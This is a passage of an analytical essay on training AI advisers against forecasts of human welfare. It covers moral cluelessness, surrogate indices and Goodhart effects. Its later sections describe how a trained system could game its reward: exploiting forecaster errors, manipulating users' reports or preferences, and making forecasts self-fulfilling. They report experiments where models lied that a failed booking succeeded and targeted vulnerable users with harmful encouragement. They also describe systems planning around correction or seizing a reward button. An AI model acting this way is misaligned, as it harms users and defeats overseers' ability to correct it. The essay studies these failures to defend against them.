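Everyday personal advice is less promising because its average effect on wellbeing after a few weeks seems to be close to zero. A well-calibrated forecaster would therefore mostly predict little difference, which can be useful to know but gives a learner almost nothing to learn from. Advice can also help some people and harm others without the average showing it, and finding out which people it helps or harms takes even larger trials.

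The effects of Ana's choice are even harder to predict. In the original example, moving in was better by 0.4 points in total for two people over two years, or 0.1 points per person per year. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is an effect of 0.05 SD. Even if a model could predict the effects on individual families as accurately as GPT-6 Astra predicts the results of experiments, it would choose the better option only about 62% of the time. But if moving in would make Bruno miserable, the effect could be ten times as large, and a forecaster that knew the family well might predict it. For a decision like hers, the check therefore works better for identifying a bad option than for choosing between two decent ones.

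All of these forecasts cover a few years at most. When effects take decades to appear, developers have no recent results they can use to train a forecaster or correct its mistakes.

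## Effects that come too late to check

Ana's choice will keep having effects after the two years she scored. She can foresee that she will have a smaller pension in 20 years if she cuts her working hours to look after Bruno, but not whom she will meet because of the move or what those people's grandchildren will do. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that unforeseeable effects like these are a reason to reject consequentialism.

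### Lenman's argument

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) set out the argument in numbered steps. A shorter version runs:

1. A great many acts, including trivial ones, help to determine who will exist in the future.
2. These acts have enormous effects that nobody can trace, and the effects people can foresee are a tiny part of the total.
3. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
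4. So if consequentialism is true, people can almost never tell whether an act is right.
5. But people can tell that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
6. Consequentialism is therefore false.

It is hard to deny that small acts can change who is born. As Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016), someone who stops to help an old woman across the road slightly delays the people nearby, who then delay others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does is partly a result of helping the old woman.

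*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses road accident figures to show how serious this can get. The average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 are fatal, or roughly one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. Over enough generations, a drive to the supermarket for milk will probably cause some deaths and prevent others.

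If an act changes which child is born, that child grows up to have different children, who meet different people, so the effects spread over time. Some philosophers hoped that the effects would fade instead. J. J. C. Smart compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond after a stone drops in.

### Cancelling in expectation and in fact

Many consequentialists reject step 3. If the right act is the one with the best expected consequences, unforeseeable effects may make no difference. Helping the old woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could walking past her. Nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other, so the two possibilities have the same probability and cancel out when we compare the options.

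The later effects don't actually cancel. Suppose helping the woman does 1 point of good and 10,000 later effects follow, each independent of the others and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected sum of the later effects is zero, but the actual sum is a random walk, moving up or down by 1 with each effect. After n effects, the total is on average about √(2n/π) away from zero.

| Number of later effects (n) | Average distance from zero | Distance as a share of n |
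|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 0.08% |

The total moves further from zero, though the shrinking share may be why people expect such effects to balance out. With 10,000 later effects, the chance that helping the woman does more good than harm overall is only 50.4%. Greaves therefore accepts Lenman's conclusion about actual consequences but rejects it for expected ones.

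This gives a trainer a reason to leave such effects out of the reward, even if the trainer could wait centuries and record them all. The sum of 10,000 effects has a standard deviation (SD) of 100 points, so the 1 point of good from helping would be an effect of only 0.01 SD. By the formula for the size of a trial, detecting it would take 15.7 / 0.01² = 157,000 cases per option, while a trainer who scored only the foreseeable effect would see the difference at once.

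Lenman objects that the reply relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when no evidence favours any of them. This principle gives contradictory results when used carelessly. For example, someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour could assign red a probability of 1/2 by listing the options as "red" and "not red", or 1/10 by listing ten colours including red.

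Greaves answers that this rules out only some uses of the principle. Everyone gives a coin an even chance of landing heads, and the usual way of drawing conclusions from medical trials starts from a similar assumption. Every story in which helping the old woman leads to disaster has an exact counterpart in which walking past her does, so her case is more like the coin than the book. That seems right. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that the reply doesn't need any such principle. Saving a child has an expected value of one life, and Lenman hasn't offered a reason against saving the child.

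### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like that of the old woman "simple cluelessness." In "complex cluelessness," people have some reason to think that one option's unforeseeable effects would be systematically better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets save young children's lives. Saving a child also affects population size, through the child's own life, any descendants, and the parents' decisions about having more children. Some people argue that the world already has too many people, and others that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

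Suppose that the child's own life is worth 60 points and the population effects are worth either +200 or −200. If p is the probability that they are good, the expected value of saving the child is

60 + 200p − 200(1 − p) = 400p − 140

The expected value is positive only if p is above 0.35. If the evidence allows any p from 0.2 to 0.8, it could be anywhere from −60 to +180.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a rational person in this position would have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so a donor may either give or not give. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set, so neither giving nor not giving would be permissible. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical reply that a rational donor settles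 on one probability, in which case there is no special problem.

Andreas Mogensen reached a stronger conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020). He finds the liberal rule plausible, and he argues that late effects matter so much and are so hard to assess that many rankings of charities are no longer justified. A donor might then have no obligation to prefer the malaria charity to one with far smaller measurable benefits. If he is right, an outcome check that counted every effect couldn't rank options with very unequal foreseeable benefits. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes.

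Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, is more optimistic. A cause is insensitive if it would have the same effect in many different circumstances, as when a switch turns on a lamp. It is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would prevent the effect, as with the old woman and the child. Friederich argues that simple cluelessness usually comes from sensitive causes, and that holding people responsible for such effects would be arbitrary, because countless other events contributed just as much. On this view, complex cluelessness usually comes from insensitive causes, whose effects are regular enough to study.

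GiveWell, a charity evaluator, studied whether the nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets for nets, lead to unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. As for overpopulation, Friederich points out that since writers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted disaster in the 1960s, life expectancy has risen, and child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen.

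This answer helps with an outcome check because it turns part of a philosophical problem into feasible research. But it is weaker for more distant effects. Half a century of progress is decent evidence about the next few decades and much poorer evidence about the next few centuries.

Greaves prefers to respond by choosing projects mainly for their expected effect on the far future. Friederich doubts that this avoids complex cluelessness. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions, and reducing nuclear arsenals might make a first strike more tempting. Unlike the malaria charity, most attempts to shape the far future have no past record to examine.

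### A related problem for duties not to harm

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this problem is less serious for consequentialists than for anyone, including deontologists, who holds two common views: that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit others by the same amount.

"The Paralysis Argument" describes a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you gain $1, and depending on the result, you either save a stranger's life or kill someone. On most deontological views, you shouldn't roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. But driving to the supermarket for milk is much the same gamble. Suppose the drive will eventually cause 50 deaths and prevent 50, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The drive scores 50 − 2 × 50 = −50, which is far worse than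 going without milk. If you stay at home, you merely allow whatever happens. The argument therefore seems to require people to do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the two views. One way to avoid the conclusion is to ignore any harm whose probability falls below some threshold. They reply that this would permit someone to press a button whose chance of killing a million people is just below the threshold.

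Another reply is that the drive makes nobody worse off in expectation, since each future person is as likely to gain from it as to lose. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer with such an ambulance, but most deontologists would still forbid it. The comparison may not hold, because the ambulance is designed to kill one person for the sake of others, while the driver who wants milk has no such plan. MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to accept a demanding duty to benefit people in the far future.

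By this argument, if designers add a moral penalty to a welfare score for every harm that a system's actions eventually contribute to, the system could score best by doing nothing. The penalty should cover only harms that one option makes more likely than another in some definite way. Greaves defines foreseeable effects this way, and includes very unlikely ones as long as the choice clearly changes their probability. The penalty would therefore still cover the million deaths that the button might cause.

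### What a time limit does

The simplest way to deal with late effects is to stop counting after a certain date, and a gentler way is to discount them. At a rate of 3% a year, each year counts for 97% as much as the year before, so the weight in the scoring formula is 0.97ᵗ. The weights add up to 1 / 0.03 over all years and to (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03 over the first n years. If an effect continues unchanged forever, the first n years therefore account for 1 − 0.97ⁿ of its total weighted value.

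| Years counted | Share of the total at 1% a year | Share of the total at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

A trainer who discounts future welfare by 3% a year and counts only the first ten years leaves out about 74% of a permanent effect's value at that rate. Most effects fade, and the share left out is smaller for those.

Discounting raises a moral problem of its own. At 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 21 lives in a hundred years, or about 4 million lives in five hundred. Whether that is defensible depends on what the 3% represents. It might be the chance each year that the effect ends, for instance because Bruno dies or a programme closes, in which case it is part of the forecast and can be corrected by evidence. It might instead express less concern for people who live later. Many philosophers reject discounting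 for that reason, and evidence cannot correct a rate chosen on that basis.

### Estimating late effects from early ones

Researchers can also estimate a late effect from a surrogate, a result that appears sooner. For example, doctors use tumour size to estimate a treatment's effect on survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early results into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs an experiment that records who was treated and the early results. It also needs older records of the same early results and the late outcome, which need not show who was treated.

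1. In the older records, find how well the early results predict the late outcome.
2. Use that relationship to predict a late outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the people who didn't get the treatment from the average of those who did.

Suppose a city offers a course for people who care for their parents, and wants to know how it affects the carers' life satisfaction ten years later. In older records, each extra point of satisfaction at six months goes with 0.5 points more at ten years, and each extra friend a carer sees every week goes with 0.2 points more. In a trial, the course raises satisfaction at six months by 0.4 points, but it takes up evenings, so carers see 0.5 fewer friends each week. The estimated effect at ten years is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.1 points.

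In general, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

where Y is the late outcome, S stands for the early results and X for what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. Let W be whether a person got the treatment and P which dataset the person is in. Y(1) and Y(0) are the person's late outcomes with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the early results. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the line | means "among people with the same".

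- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X. Among similar people in the experiment, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X. Once researchers know a person's early results, learning whether that person got the treatment doesn't improve the prediction of the late outcome.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early results lead to the same late outcomes in both datasets.

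Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then set those long-term results aside and tried to predict them from Riverside's early results, using records of 13,725 people in three other places. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

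| Quarters of early results | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. The naive estimate was almost twice as high, because the programme helped people find work sooner and its effect then faded. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the actual gain was $249.

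This is an impressive result, but the test was fairly easy. The outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so it included the six quarters used to predict it. Employment is also easier to track than welfare. And comparability failed a direct test, since people in Riverside had employment about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with the same first six quarters. Researchers could run that test only because they had the long-term results, and without such results they can't tell from the data whether the assumptions hold. If Athey and colleagues drop the surrogacy assumption and keep the other two, six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

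A surrogate can also lead to the wrong choice. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. People who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. But clickbait gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, and a company that relied on clicks would prefer clickbait.

The carers' course could do more harm if it encourages people to give up their jobs. Suppose they feel relieved at six months, but lost earnings and pensions lower their satisfaction at ten years by 0.3 points. Neither surrogate records this, so the index still shows a gain of 0.1 when the real effect is a loss of 0.2.

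### How surrogates did in nine other trials

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested surrogate indices on nine randomized trials in poorer countries. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the trials followed people for between 5 and 20 years. The average true effect was 0.105 SD, and the surrogate estimates were too low by about 0.05 to 0.07 SD, depending on the version of the method. This is most likely because the early results didn't capture some of the ways the treatments helped.

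One advantage of the method was that it removed some of the noise in people's later lives, so its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the actual long-term results.

I'd be more careful than Bernard and colleagues, who suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound. For the version they study most closely, the error averaged −0.05 SD, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 SD. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate is too high about 29% of the time. The estimates also tended to be too close to zero, which would make a harmful effect look milder than it is. Conditions were favourable because the researchers built each index from the control group of the same trial. A trainer would usually have to use records of other people in other places.

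### Forecasting decades ahead

When no suitable records exist, a trainer could ask a forecaster. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and well-informed generalists estimated how likely various countries were to get nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage.

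So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but this is weak support for welfare forecasts. The researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, and they acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed. The forecasters also predicted events, not the effects of choices. Evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to score and the data needed to check others may no longer exist, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

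Short-range accuracy doesn't guarantee long-range accuracy. If something has a probability f of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% annual risk becomes 63% over a century, while a 0.5% annual risk becomes 39%. But on one-year questions, a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.5% has a Brier score only 0.000025 worse on average than one who says 0.5%, so training on those questions would hardly correct the mistake.

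Discussion may not correct such mistakes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters to debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic about long-run threats, and neither side significantly changed the other's mind.

### The cost of working out the best choice

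Even someone with perfect forecasts might be unable to find the best course of action. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) imagines an oracle that instantly gives the moral value of any act's outcome. Finding the best of n single acts takes about n questions. When acts interact, the value of a plan isn't the sum of the values of its acts, so the oracle has to assess each of the 2ⁿ − 1 combinations separately. If the order of the acts also matters, the number grows roughly as fast as n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n).

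| Possible acts | Combinations | Combinations in every order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |

With 30 possible acts, there are more than a billion combinations, even ignoring their order. Without the oracle, a system also has to infer what causes what. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect each other's probabilities. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

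AlphaZero learns from finished games, but a system planning for the next century has no completed outcomes to learn from. This is a more serious difficulty for an outcome check than Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible. Stenseke's results concern the hardest cases and a guarantee of finding the best answer, whereas a trainer only needs to compare a few options. AlphaZero also plays chess better than any person without examining every possible game.

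### Three policies for a trainer

A trainer who has to score choices with late effects can ignore those effects, estimate them through surrogates, or give no reward.

Ignoring effects that come too late to check is right for simple cluelessness, where including them would only add noise. Hájek considers whether consequentialism could be rescued in a similar way, by appealing to short-term consequences described in fairly general terms. But as a general policy, ignoring late effects would train a system to favour choices that bring benefits now and harm later, such as giving up a pension or putting off repairs to flood defences. More training would only strengthen this mistake.

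Surrogates suit effects that appear within about 20 years and choices that resemble earlier ones with long records, such as choices about job training, schooling and medical treatment. Some late effects don't need an index; for example, Ana can look up what shorter hours would do to her pension. When a surrogate is necessary, the trainer should look for ways the choice could affect later life without showing up in the early results, as with the carers who give up their jobs. The index found only about half of the effect in the nine trials, so late benefits and harms would also tend to get too little weight compared with early ones that researchers measured directly.

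Giving no reward makes sense when a specific late effect could reverse the verdict and the evidence doesn't settle its direction. In the malaria example, a trainer should withhold the reward while p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If research narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.8, the expected value would be at least +20, and the trainer could reward saving the child. Late effects might reverse the verdict on any choice, even crossing the road, so that possibility alone isn't a reason to withhold a verdict.

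The trainer can often avoid this problem by choosing which options to compare. It is very hard to say whether saving a child is good for the world in 200 years, but two treatments that save the same number of children will have about the same effect on population. The trainer can then compare their costs and side effects without knowing whether that shared effect is good or bad.

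## Whether a system trained on the check would improve lives or only the score

Training on the welfare score makes it a target as well as a measurement. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this happens in training. At first, answers that earn more reward are better, but later the model shifts towards worse answers that still score well. A welfare score used as a training target is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers care about.

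### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 plans for Ana and Bruno, and a forecaster scores each one. A plan's score is its true welfare plus an error. Welfare and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the plan with the highest score.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 SD above the mean. The scores have an SD of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so the winning plan appears to be 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 better than average. But only half of the variation in scores comes from welfare, so only half of the winner's lead is real, and the true gain is 2.3. In general,

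true gain = apparent gain × var(welfare) / (var(welfare) + var(error))

where var is the variance, the square of the SD. Decision theorists call the shortfall the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a similar formula for AI systems that try out changes to themselves and keep whichever one measures best. Bidders at auctions face a version of it too, because the most optimistic one tends to win. When companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026).

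A true gain of 2.3 is still good, given that a perfect forecaster would have gained 3.24. The curse is worse when the options differ little. GPT-6 Astra's typical error in forecasting experiments was 0.12 SD. If the plans' true effects varied by only 0.05 SD, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would appear 0.42 SD better than average but would actually be only 0.06 SD better.

### When more searching makes things worse

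When errors are independent and follow a bell curve, comparing more plans always helps, though by less and less. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows, as with returns on shares. An enormous score is then most likely to come from an enormous error on an ordinary plan. As the required score rises, the average welfare of the plans that reach it falls back to the average of all plans, so the true gain disappears.

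Rare blunders are enough to produce a rough version of this. Suppose one forecast in 1,000 also contains a huge overestimate, and these overestimates vary so much in size that the forecast with the largest one is always the highest.

| Plans compared | Apparent gain without blunders | True gain without blunders | True gain with blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
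| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 plans, at least one almost certainly contains a blunder, and the system picks it whatever it would do to Bruno.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, looked light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because the proof that light-tailed errors are harmless assumes that the errors are independent of true quality. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero and aren't heavy-tailed, but they affect only middling options, so almost all extremely high scores go to those options. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between errors and quality explains why heavy optimization made answers worse in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues.

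*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using questions whose answers a program could check. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer in 59 combinations and worse in the other six, all in programming. One reward model did best when it chose between two answers, and choosing among 32 lowered its share of correct answers by 6 percentage points. So selecting for a higher score can produce worse answers, but this is uncommon, at least with 32 answers per question, the most this test allowed.

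Gui and colleagues also proved that if errors vary most for the worst options, heavy selection can do worse than choosing at random. This is a worry for welfare forecasts because language models' estimates of life satisfaction were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. If the same holds for forecasts of a choice's effects, the plans with the highest scores could include some of the worst.

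### Four ways to raise the score without improving lives

In the example of the 1,000 plans, the errors were there before the system started looking. A system that learns over many rounds can seek out errors, and one that talks to people can also create them.

The simplest way for the adviser to raise its score without improving lives is to exploit the forecaster's errors. Suppose the forecaster overrates any plan that includes weekly family dinners. After enough training, the adviser will put family dinners in every plan, even for families who don't get along.

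A second way to raise the score is to change how people report their welfare. If Bruno fills in a questionnaire every Monday, the adviser could remind him each Sunday of neighbours who are much worse off. He might then answer 8 instead of 7 although his week was no different.

The adviser could also change what Bruno wants. Say he misses his garden, and the adviser gradually persuades him that he is too old for gardening. He stops missing it, his satisfaction really rises, and he reports it honestly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work by Carroll and colleagues on this problem. People's emotions, beliefs and preferences are malleable, so a system rewarded for their approval has an incentive to change them. Researchers have proposed remedies, but it is unclear whether any is sufficient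 without unrealistic assumptions.

One difficulty is deciding which preferences to score by. By Bruno's old preferences, losing interest in the garden is a loss, but by the same standard, someone who lost a leg and came to love swimming would get little credit. Scoring by the new preferences credits the swimmer but also rewards the adviser for talking Bruno out of gardening. A designer could require an improvement by both standards. The adviser would then get no reward for changing Bruno's mind, but also none for treatment that an addict doesn't yet want.

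The last way to improve only the score is to make a forecast come true. Suppose the forecaster earns more reward for a lower Brier score, and Bruno has a 50% chance of settling into the care home. An honest forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on average. Now suppose the forecaster tells Ana there is a 90% chance that he won't settle. She loses heart and visits less, and the chance that he won't settle rises to 90%. The forecast then scores 0.09 on average, so the forecaster has earned more reward by making Bruno's life worse. An auditor who checked only its accuracy would also find its record excellent.

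### Models trained on users' approval

Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can learn some of these routes in training without anyone pointing them out. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies these users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

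In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence and rewarded it for encouraging those urges, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

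Real users are rarely so uniform, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions, for example as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

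The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this result means that a model's stated concern for welfare is poor evidence that it is helping.

The researchers made some users easy to manipulate, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. It does show that a model will learn through training to find them if they exist. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Rewarding results over as many as ten steps made training unstable and didn't clearly make the harm worse, though a better training method might change that.

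Later work is closer to the training an outcome check would use. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment emerges when language models compete for an audience's approval. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a forecaster built from the records of 2.5 million users of an online platform. It predicts how a user will react to an item, and another system learns from the prediction. This forecaster predicts engagement, but one that predicts welfare could be used in training in much the same way, and the training would likewise reward a system for exploiting the forecaster's mistakes.

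### Byrnes's objection to grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton hoped that rewards from the world, corrected by occasional feedback from users, would keep a system doing what users want. Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that such a system would learn to care about the measurements, or something else its designers didn't intend, rather than the people being measured.

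Byrnes's first example is a fitness assistant whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. A sufficiently powerful assistant could score highly by forcing the user to exercise, drugging them to sleep, or attaching their step counter to a paint shaker. It might understand that the user hates this. Byrnes compares that understanding to what you learn from watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn what Ahmed wants and what queuing will get him, but this gives you no reason to queue unless you already like ice cream or want to fit in with Ahmed. Similarly, a system can learn what makes people miserable without being motivated to prevent it.

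Silver suggested in an interview that a system whose overall goal was human wellbeing would notice people's distress and change course. Byrnes answers that if signs of distress lower the reward, the system can get more reward by suppressing those signs. He objects similarly to Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme. Choosing among combinations of signals doesn't help if every available combination leads a powerful system to behave dangerously. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". The system could also obtain the user's feedback by force or manipulation.

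Developers normally deal with bad behaviour by switching a system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but it fails once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can stop it.

His argument is about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models are different because they pick up human habits, including kindness, from their training text. The claim that every combination is dangerous also rests on examples in which the system can coerce people. An adviser that can only send messages can't force Ana onto a treadmill, but it can flatter or mislead her, and the experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a system doesn't need to be powerful to do this.

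One reader of the post argued on Silver's behalf that developers will have time to fix the problem before systems can do irreparable harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until someone finds it.

Someone else thought that human feedback already deals with the examples. While a system is still weak, it would get bad feedback for trying to force people, so it would learn not to. Byrnes compared this to expecting AlphaZero never to sacrifice its queen because it learns early in training that losing the queen is bad. A learner good enough to be useful also learns the exceptions to such rules.

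A third reader argued that developers can't build very capable systems without solving the problem first, because a system that games its reward will write papers that look good and code that doesn't work. Byrnes answered that people could use a reward button and press it only once they are sure. For example, someone who wants a system to earn money can wait until the money is in the bank and has passed every check. That would work until the system could seize the button. He admitted that it wouldn't work for research on AI safety, where a wrong argument can convince people for years.

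Welfare is harder to check than a bank balance, and in that respect it is more like safety research. After two years, Ana can tell how tired she is, but she can't see how Bruno would have fared in the care home. If the adviser has changed what Bruno wants, he won't regret the result, however long everyone waits before judging it.

### What a separate forecaster protects

The most basic defence is to keep the forecaster separate from the system it scores, so that training one doesn't change the other. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, warns that when the same model writes and judges answers, it can raise its own scores without getting better.

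Hindsight simulation adds the condition that nothing the chatbot writes may influence the simulated facts. This keeps the user's false hopes out of the forecast, but the chatbot can still exploit mistakes that the forecaster makes anyway, as with the large televisions.

Training could also raise ratings without improving outcomes. In the method that Liang and colleagues describe, the rater sees the simulated outcome but also remembers the conversation, so a charming chatbot might still get a higher rating for the same result. The chatbot's charm would have less influence on a rater who saw only the outcome.

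The condition doesn't protect against changes in the user's preferences. Liang and colleagues' formula represents those preferences with a fixed θ, so it can't account for a conversation that changes them. A designer would have to decide whether to use Bruno's θ from before or after the conversation.

The independence condition also doesn't stop forecasts that come true because people believe them. If the chatbot tells Ana that the care home will go badly and she visits less as a result, a good simulation will include her absence and correctly predict that Bruno will be unhappy there. The warning then looks justified, and the condition allows this because only Ana's behaviour has changed.

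### Using several measures

Adding measures reduces the optimizer's curse if their errors are independent. With four measures, each as noisy as the original score, the average has a quarter of the error variance. The top-scoring plan of 1,000 would then bring a true gain of 2.9 instead of 2.3. If all four share the same error, the gain stays at 2.3.

For manipulation, it matters more whether one trick can move all the measures. Reminding Bruno of his unlucky neighbours might raise both his mood and his life satisfaction, but not the number of times he leaves the house. That number is a useful addition until the system is rewarded for raising it, because the system may then send him on pointless walks. A more cautious trainer could score each plan by its lowest plausible value, an approach that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies as "pessimism". This penalizes plans that the measures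 disagree about, including some good but unusual ones.

### Auditing results later

An audit compares the score with what actually happened. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why developers need one. The reward keeps rising whether a model is exploiting it or everything is going well, so only a separate evaluation can reveal the problem.

A check of average welfare could easily miss targeted harm. Suppose a chatbot lowers the life satisfaction of 2% of its users by 3 points. The average falls by 0.06 points, or 0.03 SD. By the usual formula for trials, an auditor would need about 17,400 people in each group to detect that. Within the affected 2%, the drop is 1.5 SD, and about seven people in each group would be enough. So the auditor should look separately at users who seem dependent, isolated or easily led. Reading conversations from training would also help, since Williams and colleagues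 found that general tests missed what their models had learned.

Waiting longer gives a bad result more time to appear, but it doesn't help when people's preferences have changed. The auditor should also keep the results out of training, because otherwise the system would be trained to do well on the audit too. This deprives the welfare forecaster of late results, which it lacks and needs.

### Limiting optimization

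If heavy selection is the problem, a trainer can choose among fewer answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to find the point at which choosing among more answers stopped helping, and tested that limit on the other half. Applying the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations. But they needed to know which answers were correct, and a trainer would have to follow people up to learn the same about welfare.

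Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the data behind the reward. In their experiments, they treated a large model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, doubling the gain that 100 comparisons allow would take about 100 million comparisons, so collecting more surveys would be a slow way to make strong optimization safe.

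Developers usually limit optimization by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

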